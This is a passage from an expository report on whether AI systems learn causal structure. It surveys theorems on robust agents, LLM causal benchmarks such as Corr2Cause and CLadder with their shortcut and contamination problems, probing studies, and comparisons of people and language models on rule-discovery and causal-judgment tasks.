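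Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, an early language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. In its task, one feature of an object (color, shape or texture) earned a reward, and the model could alter objects to find out which. The prompt contained four worked examples that covered only two of the features. Chinchilla succeeded when the third feature earned the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning. The researchers chose the examples that worked best for the two familiar features, so the result shows only what the model could do with a good prompt.

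Another experiment shows that the causal information came from explanations the networks learned to predict. In the recordings used for training, the rewarded object was always unique in color, shape and texture at once, so it was impossible to tell from the rewards alone which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and explanations mentioning texture had the corresponding effect.

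Lampinen and colleagues argue that the results of an experiment are still interventional data when a person or a language model reads about them instead of running the experiment. This contradicts Pearl's earlier view that learning from data alone cannot get beyond association. It is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, which limits what follows from observations of a system, because a description of an experiment on that system is additional information.

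Recordings can still mislead a learner if the person recorded acted on information the learner lacks. In the hospital example, a network trained to continue the doctors' records without a column for severity would treat the drug as a sign of severe illness. If it then prescribed the drug itself, it could treat its own choice as evidence that the patient was severely ill. Lampinen and colleagues cite a warning by Ortega and colleagues that imitating experts is generally not enough for this reason. Lampinen and colleagues' own recordings largely avoided the problem because the expert acted on experimental results that were also available to the network.

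Having interventions in the training data doesn't guarantee that a model learns from them either, as most of the cell models showed.

### Whether any system is robust enough

The Richens theorems apply only to agents that meet their conditions, and it is hard to establish that any real system does. With only ten binary variables, an experimenter can leave each one alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. The 2024 theorem also requires low regret under every mixture of these combinations. Nobody could check all of these cases, so researchers can only test a small sample and assume that the agent is robust in the rest.

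Richens and Everitt acknowledge that realistic systems will not be optimal. Both papers test their methods on small simulated worlds, and the agent in the 2025 paper was not optimal even there. It learned from random sequences of actions in a world with 20 states and 5 actions. However long the researchers trained it, it failed completely at some goals of every length they tested, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. But the environment's probabilities could still be estimated from its choices with a low average error, which shrank as the agent mastered longer goals.

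Nayebi (2026) explains why this can work in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proving that low average regret is enough and that the agent's choices may be partly random. This is a much more realistic requirement, though the average is over a specific set of test goals like the choices about the door. In one version of the bound, an average regret of 4% adds at most six percentage points to the average error, on top of terms that shrink as the goals get longer. Nayebi also shows that the method can recover the effects of interventions but generally not counterfactuals, as expected from the causal hierarchy theorem.

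Co-folding models failed on altered pockets, and FourCastNet failed on storms stronger than those in its training data. These are far fewer changes than the 2024 theorem requires an agent to handle, so the theorem gives no reason to think these models have a full causal model. They might still have one, since an agent can know how its environment works and still choose badly. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles a smaller set of changes to have some causal knowledge, though less than the full graph.

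Another objection is that the 2024 theorem assumes the agent receives a description of the intervention as an input. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, calls this unnatural because real agents have to discover changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt argue that the assumption only makes the agent's task easier, so an agent that isn't told about the change must know at least as much as one that is.

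That reply works for an agent that adapts immediately. But an agent that can retrain under each new set of conditions might know nothing about causes beforehand and learn the best bet by trial and error each time. Its choices would still reveal p, but the causal information would have come from the new trials.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the 2024 theorem to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. It also considers agents that see only their own history and have no separate description of what has changed, so anything they know about the change must be in their memory. Nayebi found that when part of the state is hidden, good choices no longer reveal the environment's full workings, because different hidden processes can look the same to the agent. The agent's memory must still distinguish histories that call for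 clearly different predictions.

### A model that an outsider can recover

The Alignment Forum post also objects to the term "world model," arguing that it implies the agent contains a distinct part that represents the world, which the agent consults when it decides. The theorems show only that an outsider can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's behavior. The post compares this to a classic result in economics that people whose choices satisfy certain rules behave as if they were maximizing a numerical utility, whether or not any such number exists in their heads.

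Richens and colleagues accept much of this. They say their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Some of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for learned simulators, video generators and several other kinds of system.

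Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changed its moves, which shows that the network uses that representation. This experiment required access to the network's internals, whereas the theorems apply to agents of any design, including ones whose internals nobody can inspect.

Changing the payoffs is one way to tell from behavior alone whether an agent calculates its bets from p or has only stored its switching point. Suppose the betting agent switches at q = 0.625, and a correct bet on 1 now pays 3 instead of 1. An outsider who has recovered p = 0.8 can calculate that the agent should now switch where 3qp = 1 − qp, which is at q = 0.3125. An agent that calculates its bets from p would move to the new point as soon as it learned of the new payoffs. An agent that had only stored the old point would keep switching at 0.625 until it had more training, even though the new point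 could be worked out from its earlier bets.

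## Language models answering questions about cause and effect

A language model can answer a causal question correctly because it has read the answer or because it has worked it out. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart by asking about causes that no text describes.

### Recalling a known cause

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that language models did well at identifying which of two familiar quantities causes the other. Given altitude and temperature, for example, a model should answer that altitude affects temperature. A language model can answer from the names alone, whereas statistical methods try to infer the direction from measurements.

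Matej Zečević and colleagues called such models "causal parrots" the same year. According to the summary of their argument in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026), the models recite correlations between causal facts in their training text instead of making inferences. For example, many books explain that air gets colder higher up, so a model that has learned only which words follow "altitude" will give a correct causal answer. Such recall can be useful, since most people also know from reading that smoking causes cancer, but it doesn't help with a causal relation that nobody has written about.

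One way to rule out recall is to test a model on text written after it was trained. Haoang Chi and colleagues did this with CausalProbe-2024, a set of causal questions based on news articles from that year. According to Roy and Parbhoo, Chi's team found that strong scores on earlier benchmarks mostly reflected memorization. But new articles can describe familiar kinds of events, and articles from 2024 are no longer new to a model trained in 2026.

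### Inferring causes from correlations

Corr2Cause, a test that Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses letters as variable names so that the questions have no familiar content. Each question lists which variables correlate and asks whether a causal claim follows. The variables form a closed system, so there are no hidden causes.

Suppose A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, and the claim to test is that A directly causes C. If we assume that causes never form a loop and that effects never cancel exactly, there can be no arrow between A and B. Each must then be connected to C by an arrow in either direction, which leaves four possible graphs.

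| Graph | Would A and B correlate? |
|---|---|
| A → C → B | Yes |
| A ← C ← B | Yes |
| A ← C → B | Yes |
| A → C ← B | No |

Only the last graph fits, so the claim is valid. For example, suppose a lamp lights if either of two coins lands heads. Each coin's result correlates with the lamp, but the two results are independent of each other.

A small change to the premise reverses the answer. If A and B do correlate but become independent once we know C, the first three graphs fit and the last does not. A causes C in only one of those three. The benchmark counts a claim as valid only if it holds in every graph that fits, so the correct answer is now "no."

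About 85% of the correct answers are "no," so a program that always answered "no" would be 85% accurate without identifying any causes. Researchers therefore use the F1 score, here out of 100, which gives no credit for correct "no" answers. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) lists the original F1 scores as 20 for random guessing, 29 for GPT-4, and 33 for the best model not trained on the task. GPT-4's accuracy was 65%, lower than if it had always answered "no."

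Fine-tuned models scored well on the benchmark's original test items but much worse when the researchers altered them. RoBERTa, a small language model, fell from an F1 of 95 to 55 when they paraphrased the items, and a fine-tuned GPT-3 fell from 86 to 47 when they changed the variables' letters. Neither change affects which answer is correct, so both models had evidently learned something about the wording that was specific to the training items.

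Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, did much better without fine-tuning. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar gave them a prompt that outlined the PC algorithm, a standard method for this kind of problem. The algorithm links all correlated variables, removes each link that an independence statement rules out, finds patterns like A → C ← B, and then orients as many of the remaining links as it can. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 65. When the researchers gave each stage its own prompt and passed its results to the next, the scores rose to 84 and 80.

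The prompts helped, but they were not enough by themselves. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar report that an earlier attempt to guide models through the same algorithm left most of them below 50. In a comparison of an ordinary model with a reasoning model derived from it, the reasoning model repeatedly rechecked the same links in its trace and corrected earlier decisions. The o3-mini result therefore shows that a model can carry out a causal inference method on variables it knows nothing about, but not that it would have chosen or devised the method. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar also did not repeat the renaming test that had revealed the fine-tuned models' weakness.

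Without such guidance, even newer models can do badly. In Roy and Parbhoo's tests, the reasoning model GLM-5.1 scored only 34. Qwen3-32B scored about the same in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Part of the gap with o3-mini may come from differences in scoring, because Roy and Parbhoo averaged F1 over six kinds of claim. None of these studies tested the same model with and without the outline of the algorithm, so they don't show how much the outline contributes.

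Roy and Parbhoo raised GLM-5.1's score to 93 by placing it inside an external program. The model proposes several candidate graphs and then answers narrow questions, such as whether C would change if someone set A. After each answer, the program raises the probability of the graphs that agree with it and lowers the probability of the others. No one carries out these interventions, though Roy and Parbhoo describe the method as learning from interventions. The model answers from the same list of correlations, so its answers cannot add information about the system. The gain presumably comes from breaking the problem into smaller questions and having the program keep track of the probabilities.

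They also offer a proof that fine-tuning and prompting cannot reliably separate graphs with nearly identical descriptions. They illustrate this with a chain (A → C → B) and a fork (A ← C → B), which they say require opposite answers. But both graphs fit the same premise, as the table above implies, so the benchmark gives them the same answer. The proof also assumes that training barely changes a network's internal features, and it is unclear how well this describes reasoning models.

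### Calculating from a given graph

CLadder, another benchmark from 2023 by Jin and colleagues, supplies the causal graph and asks for a calculation. Its generator chooses a graph, a type of question and a set of probabilities, computes the answer, and turns everything into a short story with a yes-or-no question. There are ten types of question, spread over Pearl's three levels. The hospital example from the start of this report could produce these three:

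| Level | Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Are patients who took the drug more likely to recover? | 58% against 72% | No |
| Intervention | Would giving everyone the drug make recovery more likely? | 70% against 60% | Yes |
| Counterfactual | Would the patients who took it have been less likely to recover without it? | 48% against 58% | Yes |

The 48% comes from applying the recovery rates of untreated patients (80% for mild cases and 40% for severe ones) to the drug-takers, of whom 20% were mild cases and 80% severe: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48. The score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives about 50%. Some versions use nonsense words or contradict common sense, so that familiar facts don't help. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that tests like this measure whether a model infers correctly when it already has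 the information it needs.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and tested models released over several years.

| Model | Without a reasoning trace | With a reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

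These scores may not show steady progress in causal reasoning, because a random forest scored 86.8% using only superficial features, such as the length of the question, the presence of certain words, and the first, second and last numbers. It had trained on other questions from the same generator.

This is possible because the generator's questions contain patterns. For many questions about the average effect of an action, comparing the first two numbers nearly always gives the right answer. In the hospital example, a question might begin with the recovery rates of mild patients, 80% without the drug and 90% with it. Comparing these two numbers gives the correct answer, that the drug helps, without looking at the severe patients or the graph. In another type of question, the answer depends only on whether the wording is "affects" or "does not affect."

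Language models can learn such patterns too. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models that initially scored between 52% and 64%. All four scored above 80% after 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000. CLadder has been public since 2023, and many copies are online, so newer models may have been trained on it. Clarke and colleagues consider this the most likely explanation for those models' high scores.

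Their tests on altered questions support the suspicion to different degrees. Deleting the background and the causal graph lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, but a reader who sees recovery rates for mild and severe patients can often guess the missing graph. Deleting some or all of the probabilities left accuracy between 61% and 71%, though a model that only calculated should have dropped to 50%. The question generator tends to give each story effects in a consistent direction, so a model could guess the answer from the story. Because the models could not calculate the answers in this second test, it does not show whether they calculate when they have the probabilities they need.

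The sensitivity to single words is harder to excuse. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but deleting "hard" from "hard-working" made it wrong almost every time. On a nearly identical question with different variables, it was right in only 8% of runs.

Clarke and colleagues also report that no leading model did better than chance on CounterBench, a similar benchmark of counterfactual questions. This is hard to reconcile with Dai and colleagues' finding that the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 68% on it. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, which may have contributed to the discrepancy. Dai and colleagues also consider CounterBench's questions ambiguous. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79% on CounterBench, so the two benchmarks probably share some surface patterns.

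Other figures from the CLadder study show that the simple patterns Clarke and colleagues identified cannot account for all of GPT-5.5's success. On one type of counterfactual question, in which the story's rules fully determine what would have happened, the random forest scored 49%, while GPT-5.5 scored 70% without a reasoning trace and 94% with one. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 also scored 94% on the original CLadder questions that reverse the usual direction of effects and 95% on those that contradict common sense. A model that relied on familiar facts would fail on these questions, although GPT-5.5 may have seen them in training.

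Small differences between high CLadder scores mean little, because some of the questions are flawed. Dai and colleagues checked 50 of them by hand and found problems in 8, such as missing information or ambiguous wording. A perfect reasoner would score about 92% if that rate held throughout the benchmark and it could only guess on the flawed questions.

### Training on causal rules

Clarke and colleagues' fine-tuned models improved on questions from the generator that had produced their training data. In *axiomatic training*, researchers teach a model a causal rule through many examples and then test whether it applies the rule to cases unlike those examples. One such rule is that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. A model that has learned this rule from short causal chains should apply it to longer ones.

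Dai and colleagues tested how far similar training carries over. They generated 66,603 questions of 18 types, on graphs with 3 to 10 variables, and wrote them as formulas, computer code or stories. They had stronger models write worked solutions and kept those that reached the right answer. After Qwen3-8B was trained on these solutions, its accuracy on new questions of the same types rose from 25% to 53%.

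The researchers also had to address interventional questions that can be answered without reasoning about interventions. If nothing confounds X and Y, then P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y | X = x), so a model that ignores the difference between intervening and observing still gets the right answer. Without any controls, 58% of their interventional and counterfactual questions had a shortcut of this kind, and they reduced the share to 38%. Before training, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 29% of the questions with such a shortcut and 17% of those without one.

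The training also helped on other benchmarks, though less. Qwen3-8B rose from 75% to 81% on CLadder and from 33 to 42.5 on Corr2Cause, which requires inferring a graph instead of calculating from one. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on Corr2Cause, from 32 to 48. These gains are better evidence of a general skill than the fine-tuning results of 2023, when models trained on Corr2Cause itself failed when the letters naming the variables changed. Still, the models are far from mastering rules that a short program can apply without error.

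Accuracy also depended on the form of the training questions. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on only one form, its accuracy rose by an average of 20 percentage points on that form but only 8 on the other two. A model that had learned the causal rule fully independently of how the questions were presented would have gained about equally on all three.

### Longer reasoning, code and missing information

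Longer reasoning explains much of the progress on CLadder. GPT-5.5 scored 24 points above GPT-4, and 13 of those points disappeared when it answered without a reasoning trace. The trace could, for example, help the model apply the right formula or avoid arithmetic mistakes, but how it helps cannot be determined from the scores.

A model may also write a reasoning trace that has no effect on its answer. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) analyzed how the instruction, the reasoning steps and the answer depend on one another. These dependencies were closer to the ideal structure in models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, than in ordinary models or models trained to imitate a reasoning model. Dai and colleagues tested dependence more directly by altering a reasoning step and checking whether the rest of the reasoning or the answer changed. On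 medical questions, Qwen3-4B passed this test in 31% of cases before the causal training and 95% afterwards. Its answers then depended more on its written reasoning, though a model that follows an altered step may also be easier to mislead.

What code contributes is less clear. Qwen3-8B answered 35% of Dai and colleagues' questions correctly when they were written as formulas, 20% as stories and 16% as code. Roy and Parbhoo instead ran an external program to keep track of the candidate graphs. The score rose from 34 to 93, but the program also changed which questions the model had to answer.

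Code makes it easy to separate interventional questions from counterfactual ones. Suppose a program adds a hidden number r to its input, and it returned 7 when the input was 2. To find what it would have returned in that same run for an input of 4, we first work out that r was 5, then compute 4 + 5 = 9. If the question reveals r, only the addition remains, and the question is interventional. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) compared the two kinds of question and found that reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect when given the hidden value but got less than half right when they had to infer it. Many tests meant to measure counterfactual reasoning don't require this inference, so they measure something easier.

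*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested newer models on tasks closer to a data analyst's work. Each task has a newly generated story, a table of noisy data and a question, and the models can write and run code. Sometimes the correct answer is that the effect cannot be determined, which a model could not discover using a calculator or a memorized formula.

All twelve models recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. They differed much more in judging whether the data and the graph were enough to answer each question. Scores for yes-or-no answers and decisions to abstain ranged from 47% to 90% on the harder of two exams. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was second at 85%. Astra scored 96% on the easier exam. Some models answered nearly every solvable question correctly but abstained on only about half of the unsolvable ones.

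The most common reasoning error was to claim, usually because the story included an *instrument*, that an effect could be determined when it could not. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. The soil's permeability, which nobody measured, affects both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy is an instrument because it affects erosion only through irrigation. Economists often use instruments to estimate effects, but this requires further assumptions, such as that irrigation has the same effect on every field. The graph alone does not justify those assumptions. A model that uses the textbook method here has recognized a familiar pattern but applied the method where one of its conditions is not met.

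More computation did not reliably produce better answers. On the exam where it scored 96%, Astra used about 5,000 tokens per task, while some weaker models used more than 200,000. Every model had access to code, so the study does not show how well they would have done without it. The study's best results show that current models can do much more than recite known causes, because the stories and data were new and the grading depended on causal graphs that the models had to read from the text.

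### A causal direction that the answer does not express

A model may answer a causal question wrongly because it has no usable information about the cause or because it fails to use the information it has. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), Ding and Zhang tested for the second possibility in eight models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used 80 CLadder questions that contradict common sense, such as one set in a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The models' yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 53% of the time, but a linear probe on their internal activity found the direction the story supported in at least 97% of cases.

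Ding and Zhang trained the probe on questions that agree with common sense. They paired each question about whether one thing causes another with the same question with cause and effect swapped, and fitted the probe to tell the two apart. They then applied it unchanged to the questions that contradict common sense. A probe trained on arbitrary labels did much worse, so the probe's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

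However, a probe trained this way may partly detect how the question is phrased. Ding and Zhang acknowledge this and base their claim on a stricter set of problems. A directly causes B in some of these, while in others A and B only correlate, share a common cause, or appear in a sentence whose causal wording contradicts the evidence. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the probe classified every problem correctly, but the model's own yes-or-no answers were also all correct. The test that best supports the probe therefore found no gap between what the model encodes and what it answers.

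The probe also did not transfer well between phrasings. Ding and Zhang phrased the same questions five ways and trained a separate probe on each phrasing. Every probe worked on its own phrasing, but accuracy on the others averaged 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the model has a general representation of causal direction, these probes did not isolate it.

Interventions on internal activity gave mixed results. Removing the direction in one model's activity that separated the paired questions erased 96% of the difference between its outputs for them, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The model therefore uses this activity to tell a question from its reverse, but it would need to do so whether it reasons about causes or only tracks word order. Changing the activity along that direction did not reliably change the model's answers.

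In a further experiment, the researchers took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced its activity on each with its activity on a question it had answered correctly. This corrected 57% of the answers, compared with 31% when the activity came from a random question. They made the replacement after the last layer, at the position where the model produces its answer. The copied activity would therefore have carried over the other question's answer, regardless of what the model had encoded about the original question.

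The format of the question strongly affected accuracy. One 7-billion-parameter model was right 26% of the time when asked whether one thing caused the other, but 99% of the time when asked to choose between two arrows pointing in opposite directions. Offering "yes, it causes it" and "no, it does not" as options A and B helped little. The model could evidently pick out the arrow that matched the story, but relied on common sense when it had to affirm a causal claim. This is good evidence that a model can wrongly answer "no" even when it has read the text correctly. However, CLadder's stories describe the graph, so the model only had to read the arrow's direction, which is a smaller achievement than working it out.

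None of the eight models was a reasoning model. GPT-5.5, with a reasoning trace, scored 95% on CLadder questions that contradict common sense, which suggests that newer models mostly avoid this failure when they can write out their steps.

To test whether a model derives causal structure, researchers could train probes on Corr2Cause problems. The text of these problems lists only correlations, so any information the probes find about an arrow's direction would have to come from combining several statements. Researchers could then edit that information and check whether the model's other conclusions change to match, as Othello-GPT's moves did when researchers edited its internal representation of the board. For example, if the model represents A → C ← B, reversing the first arrow should also make it conclude that A and B correlate.

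Experiments on logic problems have come closer to this. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the internal activity of four models as they solved problems such as "A is true, B is false, C is (not A or not B)." Disrupting the activity for the stated facts did the most damage in early layers, for the logical expression in middle layers, and for the final question in late layers. The order stayed the same when the prompt gave the expression before the facts, so it does not just follow the order of the text. The analysis covers only problems that the models solved in both an original and an altered version, about a third of them for one model. For those problems, it shows the models using the stated facts in stages to reach a conclusion that the prompt does not contain.

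## People and language models guessing a hidden rule

Calling a model's behavior mere pattern recognition implies that people do something better. Psychologists have spent decades studying how people infer hidden rules and causes, and several groups have given language models the same tasks or close copies.

### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fit a simple rule. The students proposed other sets of three numbers and learned whether each one fit. They announced what they thought the rule was once they felt highly confident. The actual rule was that the three numbers had to be in increasing order.

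Suppose a player guesses "even numbers rising by two," tests 6-8-10 and 20-22-24, and hears "yes" both times. Every set that fits the guess will get a "yes," because it is also a rising sequence. By testing only such sets, the player becomes more confident but never learns that the rule is broader. The player could discover the mistake by testing 2-4-7, which gets a "yes" despite breaking the guess, but not by testing 6-4-2, which gets the expected "no."

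Only six of the 29 students were right the first time they announced a rule. These six tested an average of 1.79 sets that conflicted with their current idea for each set that fit it. The 22 students whose first announced rule was wrong averaged 0.24, and 15 of them never tested a conflicting set. After learning that their rule was wrong, students still chose a next set that fit it just over half the time. Even so, 21 of the 29 eventually found the rule.

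Psychologists often describe this behavior as *confirmation bias*. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that testing cases you expect to fit is usually a sensible strategy. It fails in Wason's task because the hidden rule is broader than the guess that 2-4-6 suggests. For a player who guesses "numbers rising by two," the useful test depends on the rule:

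| Hidden rule | A test that fits the guess | A test that breaks the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Any rising numbers | 6-8-10: "yes," as expected | 2-4-7: "yes," so the guess is wrong |
| Three even numbers | 1-3-5: "no," so the guess is wrong | 4-6-2: "yes," so the guess is wrong |
| Even numbers rising by two | 1-3-5: "no," so the guess is wrong | 2-4-7: "no," as expected |

Klayman and Ha also describe how people became much more successful when the experimenters called rising sequences "DAX" and all other sets "MED" instead of saying "yes" or "no." People then treated MED as a second rule to discover and tested examples of it, which led them to sets they would otherwise have ignored.

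### Rule games for language models

Language models have probably read about the 2-4-6 task, so *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with categories from WordNet, a hierarchical database of English words. In one game the hidden rule is "animals," but the three starting examples are all vertebrates: a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier. The player states a guess and proposes three more items, and a second copy of the same model judges whether they fit the rule. A player who guesses "vertebrates" and tests only vertebrates will keep getting "yes." Proposing an ant, a crab and a squid would show that the rule is broader.

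The researchers tested 12 models on 100 such games of up to 20 turns. GPT-5.2-Chat, a reasoning model, won 75%, while the best model without extended reasoning won 41%. Two small reasoning models won only 12% and 21%, fewer than any model without extended reasoning, so reasoning alone was not enough. The models without extended reasoning chose tests that fit their current guess 66% to 82% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat. Models that did this more tended to win less, and the same pattern held across individual games after the researchers controlled for differences between models. Mistakes by the judging copy had little effect.

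In the games they lost, models often guessed rules outside the hierarchy. Some guessed rules about spelling, such as that every item has exactly three vowels. GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one guess of this kind in 92% of its lost games. These guesses may result from failure as much as cause it, because a long game gives a model more chances to make strange guesses.

The 100 games have only five different answers, all of them broad categories, so a player that tends to guess broadly has an advantage. Bertolazzi and colleagues also report no results for human players, so the 75% doesn't show whether the best model does better or worse than people.

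Instructions that change how models test their guesses give more direct evidence that testing matters. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, used number rules like Wason's and tried two techniques that psychologists had developed for people. One was the DAX and MED version, and the other was an instruction to pick a property of the last test and try the opposite. With these techniques, the average success of six models that reasoned before answering rose from 42% to 56%. Among five models that answered directly, the DAX and MED version, which helps people, lowered average success from 19% to 13%.

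A model can improve without testing its guesses better. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, even though it tested fewer sets that conflicted with its guess (0.14 for each set that fit, down from 0.50). It presumably drew better conclusions from the answers it received.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 73% of the rules without special instructions. This is close to the share of Wason's students who eventually succeeded, but the model could state a new guess on each of 45 turns, while the students were supposed to wait until they felt sure.

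### Which objects switch on the machine

Developmental psychologists use a similar task to study how people infer causes. A machine lights up when certain objects are on it, and the player must find out which objects matter and whether any one of them is enough (an OR rule) or all of them must be present (an AND rule). Earlier studies found that adults tend to assume an OR rule even when the evidence supports AND, while preschool children accept AND more readily.

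GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, 2025) found the adult bias in language models of several families and sizes. They suggest that the models may have learned it from text that adults wrote. The bias shrank considerably when the researchers had a model propose many hypotheses and then eliminated those that the evidence contradicted.

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), Samiei, Yiu and colleagues let 102 adults and six models choose their own tests on a machine with four objects. To succeed, a player had to identify both the rule and the exact set of objects that mattered.

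| | Success with OR | Success with AND |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 (94%) | 34 of 51 (67%) |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 (100%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 (96%) | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 (46%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult, though its 24 games with each rule covered only six different puzzles, each played four times. Samiei and colleagues defined the "top" humans as people with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them. They emphasize that even strong models generally fell short of this group.

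Some of the difficulty with AND comes from the task. Suppose objects 1 and 2 matter, and a player tests each of the four objects alone. Under OR, only objects 1 and 2 light the machine, so the player can identify the answer. Under AND, all four tests fail, and any of the 11 sets of two or more objects could still be the right one. A lower score with AND therefore doesn't establish a bias unless the player has seen enough evidence to find the answer.

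People's performance also depended heavily on how they got their evidence. With the AND rule, 69% of adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests. In another group, people proposed tests but saw the results of a different person's tests, and only 12% succeeded. A benchmark that gives people fixed evidence may therefore underestimate how well they reason about causes.

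To separate choosing evidence from interpreting it, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used a game with four buttons. One button produces red 90% of the time, and the others produce red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then names the biased one. At first, each button has a 25% chance of being the biased one. If a button produces red once, its chance rises to

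0.25 × 0.9 / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.375

The best policy in this game is to keep pressing the available button that seems most likely to be biased, which means testing the current guess. Klayman and Ha's argument allows for such cases.

People and the best models named the right button about 61% of the time, while a perfect player would do so 68% of the time. The researchers calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have succeeded with the evidence each player had collected. Several reasoning models interpreted their evidence at least as well as people did, but every model collected less useful evidence than people did. Extended reasoning reduced the losses from poor interpretation by 10.9 percentage points and those from poor choice of evidence by only 3.0. This larger gain in interpretation could explain why Qwen3-32B improved without testing its guesses more critically.

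### When one cause explains away another

On some causal judgments, many models come closer to the correct pattern than people do. In the earlier example, a lamp lights if either of two coins lands heads. If the lamp is on, the first coin has a two-thirds chance of being heads. If we then learn that the second coin landed heads, which is enough to light the lamp, the chance for the first drops back to 50%. Psychologists call this drop *explaining away*. If the second coin landed tails instead, the first must be heads, so its chance is 50 percentage points higher than when the second landed heads.

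In an earlier experiment by Rehder and Waldmann, 48 students read that two things, such as urbanization and low interest in religion, each cause social mobility. They then judged how likely one cause was when the effect was present and the other cause was either present or absent. Their judgments in the two cases differed by only about 10 points. When they knew nothing about the effect, the students also thought one cause more likely if the other was present, although the two causes were supposed to be independent.

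In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave four older models the same questions. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro judged one cause more likely when the other was present, which is the opposite of explaining away. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than the students.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) extended the comparison to more than 20 models. Most treated the two causes as independent and explained away more strongly than people did. Irrelevant sentences weakened explaining away in many models, but asking the models to reason step by step largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in much the same pattern when random strings replaced the names of the causes, so its performance did not depend on familiar facts about religion or cities.

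The students' weak explaining away may be partly reasonable, because the stories did not rule out other causes. Suppose the lamp also lights half the time when both coins land tails. If the lamp is on and the second coin landed tails, the first coin has a 67% chance of being heads, instead of 100%. If the second landed heads, the chance is still 50%, so the difference shrinks from 50 percentage points to 17. Dettki and colleagues found that people allowed more for such unmentioned causes than most models did, which could be an advantage outside the laboratory. But another cause of the light would not make the coins depend on each other, so the students' other error is not reasonable on these grounds.

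### Everyday reasoning as pattern matching

If a person north of a painting turns around, the painting is still to the south, because turning doesn't change the person's position. Many people get questions like this wrong, though they do better when the landmark is a distant city. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) argues that people make such errors because they reason the way language models do. Both match the whole situation, including irrelevant details, to familiar patterns, according to the paper, instead of extracting its abstract structure and reasoning from that.

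In one study, 142 people and 46 models answered 433 short problems about everyday events. People chose the right answer 71% of the time. A second group of people tended to repeat their own errors when they saw the same problems again, so the mistakes were not random. Gemma-4-12B, the model whose answers most resembled people's, was right 61% of the time and did poorly on many of the same types of problem.

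Changing one irrelevant word could have a large effect. When people were told that coffee was on the table and someone turned on the stove, 79% said the coffee would get colder. When the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1% said the stew would get colder. People may have assumed the cook was about to heat the stew, a sensible reading of an incomplete story. That possibility makes the example weaker evidence of faulty reasoning, but the example still shows that people use what they know about stew as well as the stated facts.

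Studdiford and Lupyan then searched the models' attention heads for the source of the similarity. For each problem, they wrote some versions that changed the relation and the answer ("north" to "south") and others that changed only an irrelevant object ("painting" to "mountain"). They patched activity between versions and identified heads that responded mainly to the relation and heads that responded mainly to the object.

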